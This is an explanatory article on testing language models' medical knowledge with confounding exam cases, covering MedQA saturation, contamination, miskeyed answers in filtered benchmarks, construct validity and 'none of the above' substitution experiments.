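# Testing Language Models' Clinical Knowledge with Confounding Cases: Methods and Limits

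## Medical exam scores and what a confounding case adds

A confounding case is a medical test question in which the most noticeable clue points towards a wrong answer. Researchers write such cases to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns to predict how a passage continues from an enormous body of text and, in doing so, learns enough about most subjects, including medicine, to answer questions. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers that anyone can give to any model and score in the same way. On the best-known medical benchmark, the leading models now answer about 97% of the questions correctly, compared with the 87% that researchers usually quote for human experts. That score doesn't show how a model reached its answers. It may have worked from the details of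 the patient or from the patient's resemblance to many others in its training text, and researchers use confounding cases to try to find out which.

### The exam question

Most medical benchmarks borrow their format from licensing exams, which rely on the single-best-answer question. Here is an invented one:

> A 24-year-old man comes to the emergency department after a day of abdominal pain. The pain began around his navel and has moved to the lower right side. He feels sick and has no appetite. His temperature is 38.1 °C, and pressing on the lower right abdomen hurts. His testicles and his urine test are normal. He has never had an operation. What is the most likely diagnosis?
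>
> A. Kidney stone
> B. Acute appendicitis
> C. Meckel's diverticulitis
> D. Testicular torsion

The short description of the patient is the vignette, and together with the closing question it forms the stem. The four lettered choices are the options. B is the answer key, the answer examiners count as correct, and A, C and D are distractors. C is possible because about one person in fifty has a Meckel's diverticulum, a small pouch on the intestine left over from development before birth, and when it becomes inflamed the pain can be indistinguishable from that of appendicitis. But C is much less likely than B, which is why examiners ask for the best answer.

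*An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams* explains that distractors are meant to divert candidates who lack the knowledge. They must be plausible to do this. *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions* counts a distractor as non-functioning if fewer than 5% of examinees choose it. Testicular torsion would probably be a non-functioning distractor in a question about a patient with normal testicles.

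*The pearls and pitfalls of setting high-quality multiple choice questions* recommends that a vignette give an age, a gender, a setting and specific information that points to the best option. Boston University's *Best Practice MCQ* (2025) advises against irrelevant details and "none of the above". This advice suits an exam that has to rank students fairly, but it means that in a well-made question nearly every detail matters, the right answer is always listed, and the information is always sufficient. None of this is guaranteed with a real patient. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumption of sufficient information among the limits of its own test, since a patient's records and results may leave a decision unresolved.

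### MedQA and its ceiling

Freyer and colleagues used the MedQA benchmark. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, assembled it from real and mock medical board exams that were free to read online. The English part has 12,723 questions in the style of the US licensing exam, of which 1,273 form the test set. To stay within fair-use law, they deleted one wrong option from each question at random, which left four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The best system they tried, which searched 18 medical textbooks and read the passages it found, scored 36.7%.

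MedQA was an attractive benchmark because it was large and public, a computer could grade it without a doctor's help, and its questions came from exams that people already trusted to license physicians. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2024) compares model scores with a human passing mark of 60% and an expert score of 87%, and shows how quickly models closed the gap. The best specially trained system of 2022 scored 50.3%. By December of that year, Codex, an OpenAI model built mainly for programming, had narrowly passed with 60.2%. In 2023, GPT-4 and Google's Med-PaLM 2 both reached about 86%.

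Since then, scores have come close to the maximum. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 answered 96.2% of a 500-question sample correctly. In October 2026, Freyer and colleagues ran the whole test set. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.86% (1,233 correct answers) and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.78% (1,232). Eleven of the fifteen generative set-ups they tried scored between 94% and 97%. Top models also score highly on exams outside the United States. In *JMed48k* (2026), they averaged about 95% across the licensing exams of eleven Japanese health professions.

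Researchers call a benchmark in this state saturated. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave MedQA to twelve models, from ones small enough to run on a hospital's own computers to commercial flagships. All twelve answered the same 668 of the 1,273 questions correctly and missed the same 12. Those 680 questions affect every score equally, so they can't help rank the models. The other 593 mostly separate weak models from strong ones. The margins of error for the top four models overlapped, and Nananukul and Kejriwal concluded that the test can sort models into tiers but cannot rank those in the top tier.

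One remedy for saturated medical question sets is to test rarer knowledge. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the saturation of older sets to their reliance on basic recall, and reports that its 61 models averaged only about 24% on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions. Confounding cases can require only ordinary medical knowledge and still be difficult because of how the clues relate to the answer.

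### Contamination and the familiar pattern

A model can get an exam question right because the question or its answer was in its training data, a problem called contamination. MedQA is highly vulnerable to this because the dataset and its source websites have been public for years. Models do memorise such material when developers train on it directly. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that models given extra training on medical question sets could regenerate 14% to 21% of the answer options that the researchers had removed.

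Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of commercial models, so Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for contamination indirectly. They gave each model only the four answer options of a question and told it to write the question. A separate model then judged whether the attempt matched the original. Across MedQA and two similar question sets, the share of questions rebuilt ranged from 9.3% to 26.8%, depending on the model.

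A model may be able to rebuild a question it hasn't memorized, because the answer options can reveal a lot about the case. Anyone who reads "kidney stone, appendicitis, Meckel's diverticulitis, testicular torsion" could guess that the patient is a young man with pain low in the abdomen. Comparing accuracy is more useful. On average, the models scored 88.4% on questions they could rebuild and 81.0% on the rest. Part of that gap probably exists because easy questions are also easier to rebuild. Memorization seems to account for only a few points of these scores.

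The other worry is harder to dismiss because it applies even to questions that no model has seen before. Many textbooks describe pain that starts at the navel and moves to the lower right, with fever and nausea, just before the word "appendicitis". A model can pick appendicitis from that association alone, without using the rest of the vignette. Doctors take the same shortcut, and it usually serves them well. But an ordinary exam question gives full marks for either the shortcut or careful reading, so we can't tell from the score which one the model used. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence of contamination in its exam questions, but still concluded that standard multiple-choice scores were an unreliable guide to competence because guessing strategies and biases in how models choose among options can inflate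 them.

Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 MedQA questions that may depend on a picture, which the models did not receive. The difference between their two published totals shows that GPT-6.1 Sol answered about 104 of these correctly. Most of the pictures may have been unnecessary, but nobody reviewed them. Still, a correct answer is evidently weak evidence of which parts of a question a model needed.

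### What makes a case confounding

In a confounding case, a prominent cue favours a wrong answer, or the answer a reader would expect is unavailable or unjustified. The case usually also contains a decisive detail, a finding that rules out the tempting answer or establishes the right one.

Ordinary exam questions also contain misleading details, so they differ from confounding cases in degree. One of the sample questions that Jin and colleagues print describes a man with pain on urinating after unprotected sex on holiday. The vignette mentions that his mother has rheumatoid arthritis, and the options include lupus, another autoimmune disease. But the prominent cue is the unprotected sex, which points to the right answer, chlamydia, whereas the prominent cue in a confounding case would point to a wrong one.

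The term "confounding case" is not standard. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, call their altered cases "traps". Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning*, refer to "adversarial" answer choices. Both groups borrow the term Einstellung effect from psychology, where it describes how a familiar method of solving a problem can blind people to a better one. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, use "misleading context" for false claims added to a question. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) uses "distracting statements" for irrelevant sentences that sound clinical. These are easy to confuse with "distractors", the examiners' term for wrong answer options.

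In the term "confounding case", "confounding" has its everyday sense of confusing someone. In statistics, a confounder is a factor that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, and so creates a misleading link between them. If coffee drinkers get more lung cancer because more of them smoke, smoking is the confounder. A confounding case involves a single patient and doesn't estimate cause and effect in this way.

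Six types cover most of what researchers have built. The examples below are invented.

| Type | Example | Tempting answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disease that mimics another | Sudden chest pain with an abnormal heart tracing, and a much lower blood pressure in one arm than in the other | Heart attack | A tear in the wall of the aorta |
| An irrelevant but striking finding | A red, swollen big toe with urate crystals in the joint fluid, on a leg with a large birthmark | A blood-vessel disorder | Gout |
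| An atypical presentation | An 80-year-old woman with diabetes who has nausea, tiredness and a rising heart-damage marker, but no chest pain | Stomach infection | Heart attack |
| A missing correct option | A plain case of appendicitis, with appendicitis absent from the list | The nearest disease on the list | None of the above |
| Too little information to act | A man who reports dizziness, with no examination or test results | A drug for dizziness | Obtain more history |
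| A false statement in the question | A severe allergic reaction, plus an invented guideline that forbids adrenaline after the age of 60 | Withhold adrenaline | Give adrenaline |

Several of these deliberately break the rules for writing exam questions. Boston University tells its question writers to leave out irrelevant findings, and *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* lists "none of the above" among the flaws that reviewers commonly report in medical exams.

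Some cases mix these types. Kim and colleagues describe a lethargic patient who was born without a brain and takes two drugs that make bleeding more likely. The familiar pattern suggests a brain bleed, which is impossible in this patient, and the correct answer is to obtain more history. An option to seek more clinical data appears in 53% of their questions. Zhou and colleagues divide misleading claims by content into reversed relationships, altered thresholds, reinterpreted symptoms, invented exceptions and "spurious anchoring". *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes the last category as an extraneous or exaggerated detail meant to trip up pattern matching, so it overlaps with the striking but irrelevant finding.

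### Changing one detail

The appendicitis question becomes a confounding case with one edit. Replace "He has never had an operation" with "A surgeon removed his appendix when he was twelve", and leave everything else alone. The pain, the fever and the tenderness still suggest appendicitis, but the patient no longer has an appendix. The key moves from B to C. (Very occasionally a surgeon leaves a stump that becomes inflamed years later, so a careful designer would have physicians confirm that C is now the best answer.)

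Asking both versions as a pair is more informative than asking the altered question alone. If a model answers B to the ordinary version and C to the altered one, the operation evidently changed its answer, as the designer hoped. If it answers B both times, the familiar pattern has outweighed the decisive detail. If it moves from B to A or D, the edit had some effect, but the model may not connect Meckel's diverticulitis with this kind of pain. If it misses the ordinary version, its answer to the altered one is hard to interpret, because it may lack the relevant knowledge. Chen and colleagues therefore take only the pairs in which the model got the ordinary case right, and their main measure is the share of those in which it repeats the original diagnosis on the altered case.

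One pair proves very little. A model that guesses will pick C a quarter of the time, and questions about a patient whose appendix has already been removed are not new, so a model may have learned that pattern. Designers therefore need many pairs spread over many conditions. Chen and colleagues built 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases.

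## What must hold before a score counts as evidence of expertise

Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of confounding cases correctly. One might conclude that it has the competence of an expert, and then that a hospital could safely use it. Both steps need more than the score. They rest on five assumptions:

1. The answer key is right.
2. The decisive detail led the model to its answer, rather than luck or some other clue.
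3. The cases are a fair sample of the field that the claim of expertise covers.
4. Experts do better on these cases than novices.
5. Models with higher scores also perform better in the clinic.

Psychologists measure things they cannot see, such as intelligence and depression, and two of their terms apply here. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability its designers say it measures, and all five assumptions bear on it. Its predictive validity, the subject of the fifth assumption, is the degree to which scores predict performance in the situation that matters.

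### Failures are stronger evidence than successes

A model that keeps diagnosing appendicitis in a man who had his appendix removed at twelve has a weakness, however well it does elsewhere. If it picks Meckel's diverticulitis instead, it can account for a missing appendix in this type of question, but it might still overlook a missing gallbladder or a drug that distorts a blood test.

Failing a case counts as evidence against a model's expertise only if the case is fair, meaning that the answer key is right, the vignette contains enough information, and competent doctors would agree on the answer. Even then, the failure does not show that the model is worse than a doctor, since doctors fail fair cases too. Comparing the two requires giving doctors the same cases.

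Even a perfect score on 100 cases of one type is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. A model that errs 3% of the time would still get all 100 right about once in twenty attempts, because 0.97 to the 100th power is about 0.05.

A model can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason. *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu et al., 2025) includes a question about a 64-year-old man who injured his shoulder in a fall on his farm. Doctors put the joint back in position, but ten days later he can't lift his arm out to the side. One model reasoned that the injury had damaged the nerve to the deltoid muscle, and chose a test of nerve and muscle function. The correct answer is an MRI scan of the shoulder, because a torn rotator cuff is more likely in a man of that age. The model's written reasoning shows that it settled on the first plausible explanation. If it had chosen the MRI, it would have earned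 the same mark whether it suspected a torn rotator cuff or merely associated injured shoulders with MRI scans.

Medical educators learned long ago to be careful about generalising from a few cases. In the 1970s, researchers watched doctors work through simulated patients and found that a doctor's success on one case was a poor predictor of success on the next, a pattern educators call context specificity. A doctor who handles a confusing chest pain well may do badly with a confusing rash, because knowledge of the particular diseases matters more than general diagnostic skill.

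The usual remedy is to test people on many cases. If $r$ is the correlation between examinees' results on any two cases, then scores on two separate tests of $n$ cases each should correlate at about

$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With an illustrative $r$ of 0.2, a test with one case has a reliability of 0.2. Ten cases raise it to 0.71, sixteen to 0.8 and thirty-six to 0.9. But the formula assumes that the longer test draws its cases from the same pool as the shorter one. A thousand vignettes about missing organs would measure very reliably how well models deal with missing organs, but would not test how they deal with the rash.

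### Keeping the questions that models get wrong

As models approach full marks on a benchmark, designers look for harder questions, and an obvious way to find them is to keep the ones that current models fail. But a model can be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong, so this method may also keep questions with incorrect keys.

Suppose 50 questions in a bank of 1,000 have the wrong answer in the key. A designer gives all 1,000 to a good model and keeps the ones it is marked wrong on. The model gets 10% of the correctly keyed questions wrong. On the miskeyed ones, it usually gives the correct answer, so it is marked wrong 90% of the time.

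| | Sound key | Wrong key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bank | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Share the model "misses" | 10% | 90% | |
| Questions kept | 95 | 45 | 140 |

Questions with wrong answer keys made up 5% of the bank but make up 32% of the questions kept (45 of 140). A doctor who always answers correctly would score 95% on the original bank and about 68% on the new test. Anyone who didn't know about the wrong keys would think that even superb doctors found these questions hard.

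A better model makes the problem worse. If it misses only 3% of the sound questions, roughly the leading models' current error rate on MedQA, the designer keeps about 28 sound questions and the same 45 miskeyed ones, so more than 60% of the test is miskeyed. Checking the keys after filtering helps a great deal. In the original example, reviewers who caught 30 of the 45 bad keys would cut the miskeyed share from 32% to about 14%. The same arithmetic applies to confounding cases that a designer keeps because models fail them.

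Zuo and colleagues built MedXpertQA with filters of this kind. They began with 37,543 questions from sources such as licensing exams and the exams of 17 American medical specialties, and ended with 4,460, of which 2,005 include images. One filter used models. It dropped any question that a small model answered correctly four times out of four, and kept those that every model missed. The other used the recorded answers of human examinees, and scored each question by how far their choices were from the key:

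$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of options, $y_i$ is 1 for the keyed option and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the share of examinees who chose option $i$. If 70% of examinees choose the key and 10% choose each of three distractors, $B$ is 0.03. If 20% choose the key, 60% agree on one distractor and 10% choose each of the others, $B$ is about 0.26 and the question is rated much harder. An excellent confounding case could produce this second pattern, but one would also expect it from a question with the wrong key.

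Zuo and colleagues took their questions from established exams and textbooks, and physicians reviewed every question that survived the filters. The reviewers found many errors, partly because two language models had reworded the questions and written extra distractors to bring each text question up to ten options. In the text part alone, 399 questions had unsuitable options and 73 contained inconsistent information. The reviewers corrected most of the flagged questions and deleted 223 across the whole benchmark. The published tally of errors has no category for wrong answer keys, so it gives no estimate of how many questions had one.

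The filter also affects how models compare with each other. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to help select the questions later scored 21.3% on the text part of the test. Its score is low partly because the designers favoured questions it got wrong. Models that were not used in the filtering did not have this disadvantage.

### The answer keys of Humanity's Last Exam

The best-documented case of this problem comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark whose final set has 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in many fields, including medicine. Contributors had to show that leading models failed a question before they could submit it. Reviewers then rated the submissions but didn't have to verify a question's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes.

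In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% had answers that were incorrect or misleading in light of published research. One disputed question is about how long a single-dose drug ampoule remains usable after it is opened in a sterile environment. The listed answer is one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US standard to mean that the one-hour limit applies to vials and that a pharmacist should use an ampoule immediately.

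Phan and colleagues responded with their own checks, estimating that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answer keys overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, so much of the gap between 18% and 29% probably comes from how many experts have to object. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason, examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

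The largest check so far is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba. Of the 2,500 questions, it passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because its experts couldn't settle them. Many of the revisions corrected only the explanation that accompanied the answer. But among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first screening, 38% had an invalid answer. One of these described a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves most of the muscles of the eye. The key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The corrected answer is the nerve's own nucleus, in the midbrain, so a neurologist who answered correctly would have lost the mark under the original key.

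Zhai and colleagues then tested models on both the original and revised versions of the questions whose wording or key they had changed. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% on the originals to 52% on the revisions, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 20% to 50%. Over the whole text-only exam, GPT-5.2's score rose from 33% to 43%. Some of this gain may be circular, because models helped to flag suspicious questions and propose repairs, so the new keys could favour the answers that models tend to give. But human experts made the final decisions, the gains are too large and too consistent across companies to dismiss, and the error in the eye-nerve example is clear from any textbook.

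These audits show that the share of bad answer keys in a filtered set can be far above the 5% in the example. They cannot show how much of the error came from the filter, because they examined only the questions that passed it.

Model failure is a better guide to which questions need checking. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models on statistics exams, compared every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly with the original exam papers. Two questions from a high-school exam had the wrong answer key. The rest were difficult, needed a picture or depended on another question. The 12 MedQA questions that all twelve of Nananukul and Kejriwal's models missed should be checked in the same way before anyone treats them as the hardest in the set.

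### How many cases are enough

Small tests have another problem, even when every key is right. If a model answers a proportion $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

One experiment with altered answer options used 68 questions. A score of 60% on that many questions has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the model's accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 72%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,000 questions.

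Comparing two models on the same questions is more efficient, because only the questions on which they disagree matter. But 68 questions may produce few disagreements. Suppose the models disagree on ten, and the first is right on eight of them and the second on two. The first model then leads by six correct answers, or almost 9 percentage points. Ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about one time in nine, so the lead could easily be luck.

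These margins of error reflect only chance variation in which questions ended up on the test. They don't account for errors in the answer key or the possibility that the whole question pool differs from the patients doctors see.

### Whether experts do better than novices

If a test measures medical expertise, specialists should beat students on it. Confounding cases need to be checked for this, because some tricky questions reward guessing what the examiner intends and others penalise people for knowing too much. For example, one question in Humanity's Last Exam is about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the keyed answer is oganesson. People who know more chemistry are less likely to give that answer. FutureHouse objected that laboratories have made only five atoms of oganesson, that chemists expect it to be a solid, and that some doubt it behaves like a noble gas.

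MedXpertQA aims to measure expert-level knowledge, but the human score that Zuo and colleagues report, labeled "Expert (Pre-Licensed)", comes from senior medical students and trainees preparing for licensing exams. This group averaged 42.6% on the text questions. OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, scored 44.7% on a tenth of them (about 245 questions), with a margin of error of about 6 points, which puts it level with this group. It is still unknown how a cardiologist would do on the cardiology questions.

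Even the students' 42.6% is hard to interpret. Zuo and colleagues calculated it from the same records of human answers that they had used to pick out hard questions, so the selection lowers it. But the students saw the original questions, most of which would have had fewer than ten options, and this raises the figure by making guessing easier. Zuo and colleagues argue that their rewriting had little effect on human accuracy, but they didn't test the final version on people.

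### Checking MedQA against hospital notes

Designers of hard benchmarks often don't claim that a high score means a model is safe. Zuo and colleagues warn that benchmark performance doesn't imply clinical readiness. Other researchers have tried to measure the gap between the two.

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) looked at the evaluation data in the 100 most cited papers on medical language models and found that 60% relied on public benchmarks made from medical exams. They argue that researchers adopted these exams because it's natural to think of a model as a kind of trainee doctor. A licensing exam works as a proxy for human readiness because examiners have refined it over decades of watching how people perform. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that it works the same way for a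 language model. They propose that researchers test a benchmark before using it to test models, as psychologists do with questionnaires.

The researchers demonstrated this on MedQA, using records from a large academic hospital. For each question, they took the correct answer, classified it as a drug or a diagnosis, and translated it into a standard medical code. They then searched the hospital's records for ten progress notes in which a physician had written that drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". This gave them ten real patients for each exam question, whose cases supposedly required the same knowledge as the question. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and several models from a public leaderboard of medical models on both the questions and the notes.

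If MedQA had perfect predictive validity, a model that got a question right would also get the matching patients right. Alaa and colleagues therefore measured α, a model's accuracy on the notes that match the questions it answered correctly. The first three columns below are their results. The last is an approximate calculation from those results, which assumes that every question carries equal weight and that all the published figures cover the same questions.

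| Model | MedQA | Notes, overall | Notes, if MedQA answer right (α) | Notes, if MedQA answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Every model did worse on the notes than on the exam, and the ranking changed too. Llama 3 came sixth of seven on MedQA and first on the notes, while GPT-4 fell from second to sixth. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about zero, so using MedQA to choose a model for this hospital would have been no better than choosing at random.

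A model's overall MedQA score did not carry over to the notes, but its answers to individual questions do appear to help predict which diagnoses and drugs it can handle there. Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct answer is little help in predicting success on the matching patients, because α is not much higher than overall accuracy on the notes. This seems too pessimistic, because overall accuracy already includes the questions the model got right. A fairer comparison is with the questions it got wrong. JSL MedLlama's accuracy on the matching patients was 49% when it had answered the exam question correctly and 18% when it had not. Four other models show gaps of between 17 and 36 points, and only GPT-4 and Chimera Llama show small ones. Some of the gap may exist because common diseases are easier in both settings.

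There are several reasons to be cautious about these scores. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, which may reflect its caution with such material more than its medical knowledge. It also scored only 71% on MedQA, when other researchers had reported about 86%, so the set-up may not have suited it. Two patients with the same diagnosis in their notes can be very different, and Alaa and colleagues accept that matching by answer might not be the best measure of similarity. The answer key was the physician's written plan, and physicians are sometimes wrong. All the models are also now several generations old.

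The other half of the experiment concerns the third assumption, that the cases are a fair sample of the field, which psychologists call content validity. Alaa and colleagues used software to extract the medical concepts in each MedQA vignette and each hospital note, and sorted both into 15 types of clinical situation. MedQA covered a range of situations but had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. The hospital notes contained far more concepts than the vignettes, many of them irrelevant to the decision. Real patients also don't come with answer options, and every model's accuracy fell when the researchers increased the number of options in MedQA.

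This last result matters for confounding cases because an exam vignette with one misleading clue, though harder than an ordinary vignette, may still be much tidier than a hospital note. In a note, the decisive detail is mixed in with dozens of others, and nobody has listed the possible answers. Notes are also only a record of care, and the direct test of prediction is a trial in which people use a model to make decisions.

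Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals could check public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the validation scores, which would keep patient data private. Researchers could then rank benchmarks by how well they predict performance in hospitals. Critics might reply that medicine changes too fast for any fixed benchmark, or that studies should measure a model's effect on doctors' decisions instead. Alaa and colleagues answer that few researchers can put a model into a working hospital, so benchmarks will remain the easiest way to evaluate new models.

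### What benchmark designers usually check

Few medical benchmarks come with this kind of evidence. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind MedEinst, developed a checklist called MedCheck and applied it to 56 medical benchmarks in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. The checklist has 46 criteria, covering a benchmark from design to long-term maintenance. Each benchmark scored 0 for each criterion it failed to meet, 1 for each it met partly and 2 for each it met fully.

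Of the 56 benchmarks, 31 had no clear process for checking the reliability of their questions and answer keys through data audits or expert review, and 49 did nothing to address contamination, the risk that a model has seen the test questions in training. A designer can reduce that risk by using questions written after the model's training data ends, or by putting a unique string in the files so that developers can find them and exclude them from training.

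The criterion closest to confounding cases is robustness, meaning whether a benchmark tests how models respond to changes in the input. Fifty of the benchmarks did not test this. Twenty-seven scored only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it, and 51 had no way to test whether a model can express uncertainty. This last gap matters when the right response is to ask for more information, because a model can't get credit for that response if the benchmark doesn't allow it.

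The results for sampling were somewhat better. There was a convincing case that 30 benchmarks covered the knowledge they were meant to cover, but 37 were not diverse or representative enough, and only 21 used highly realistic clinical scenarios.

These counts probably overstate how careless designers have been. The reviewers worked only from public documents and gave the lower score when a description was vague, so a designer who checked the answer keys thoroughly but never wrote about it would get no credit. GPT-4o generated the initial scores, and the human reviewers, who were language-technology researchers with experience in clinical data, saw them before giving their own. The three reviewers agreed well on the five benchmarks they all scored (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). After that, each benchmark had one main reviewer, and weekly meetings settled doubtful scores.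 The sample also includes collections such as CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays from 2019, whose designers were unlikely to have planned for chatbots.

For someone reading a model's score, an undocumented check of the answer key is almost as unhelpful as no check. If a benchmark's designers don't report who verified the key, readers can't tell whether a model that scores 68% lost the remaining points because of gaps in its knowledge or errors in the key.

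## Experiments that change the answer options or the exam format

If "None of the other answers" replaces "Acute appendicitis" in the earlier appendicitis question, the patient and the medical knowledge required stay the same. Someone who diagnosed appendicitis from the vignette should notice that it is missing and choose the new option, but someone who was only looking for the closest match may choose Meckel's diverticulitis.

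Researchers change the answer options or the exam format to find out how much of a high score reflects medical knowledge. They argue that if a model's accuracy falls while the medicine stays the same, the original score depended partly on something else, perhaps lucky guessing, the elimination of weak distractors, or contamination. This argument assumes that the change doesn't make the question harder for someone who has the knowledge, which is doubtful when the change makes "none" the right answer.

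### Replacing the right answer with "none"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers" in 100 MedQA questions. A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct in each, and 68 questions remained. Six models, instructed to reason step by step, answered both versions of these questions. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

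| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy with "none" | Net loss, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% | 6 |
| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.24% | 61.76% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.65% | 58.82% | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85.29% | 48.53% | 25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.88% | 42.65% | 26 |

(The article's text attaches three of these losses to the wrong models. The figures here are from its table, where the counts add up.)

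Blind guessing explains little of the larger drops. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the original questions and picks at random among four options on the rest. Its expected score is

$$k+\frac{1-k}{4}.$$

Llama-3.3-70B's original 81% then implies that it could answer about 75% of the questions without guessing. If it had also detected every time that the correct answer was missing, it would have scored at least 75% on the altered questions, but it scored 43%. Partial knowledge could explain more of the gap, because a model that can rule out two distractors but can't distinguish between the other two options will often get the original question right and may well get the altered one wrong.

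DeepSeek-R1's loss is much less striking. Bedi and colleagues report that it is statistically significant, but only barely. If the model lost six questions and gained none, the comparable chance result is six flips of a fair coin all landing the same way, which happens about 3% of the time.

Lasik and colleagues found bigger drops when they made the same substitution in Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. On the English version of the final exam for medical graduates, Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 82.6% to 14.1%. The score of the best of their 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, fell from 89.0% to 57.0%.

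Two differences in method probably account for part of this. Lasik and colleagues restricted most models to giving a bare answer letter, without writing out any reasoning first. They also selected the questions with text-matching rules, whereas Bedi and colleagues had a clinician review each one, and the clinician approved only 68 of 100. If the same share of the Polish substitutions were sound, a doctor who always answered correctly would score only 68% on them, and Qwen3.5-122B's 57% would look much better. Nobody knows whether the share is the same for both exams.

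*Context Matching is not Reasoning* (Wen, Lu and colleagues; final version in *npj Digital Medicine*, December 2025) tests three assumptions behind multiple-choice exams: that candidates apply their knowledge instead of reciting memorised answers, that they answer consistently when the form of the question changes, and that they can tell when no option is right. To test the third, the researchers took questions that their models had already answered correctly and replaced the right answer with "None of the above". All eight models often failed to choose it. The researchers then removed that option too and instructed the models to reply "none of the above" if nothing on the list was correct. Most models did so less than 40% of the time.

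The researchers chose questions that every model in this experiment had answered correctly, so each model started at 100% and its score could only fall. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky. But questions that several models all get right tend to be easy, and Wen and colleagues expect worse results on a typical set.

### Whether people find "none" harder too

Bedi and colleagues reason that a model that works through medical problems should do equally well on both versions. They didn't test doctors on either version, but educators have studied "none of the above" for decades, and their results weigh against this reasoning.

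The altered question may be unfair. An ordinary exam question asks for the best answer on the list, so the distractors can be partly right. With "None of the above" on the list, candidates must instead judge whether any of them is right enough. Once appendicitis is removed, a sensible candidate might choose Meckel's diverticulitis as the most likely diagnosis left. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* warns against using "None of the above" in questions that call for judgement, because candidates have to weigh each option against everything that isn't listed. According to *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, the option can also stop well-prepared students from showing what they know.

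A clinician's check removes the worst of these questions, but not the other problem, which is that people are reluctant to choose "none" even when it is plainly right. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8%, a relative drop of about 32%, when "none of the above" was the correct answer. In the MedQA experiment, the relative drop was 10% for DeepSeek-R1, 17% for o3-mini, 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 47% for Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison is rough because the questions were different and the students were not doctors, but a drop of this kind is evidently not unique to language models.

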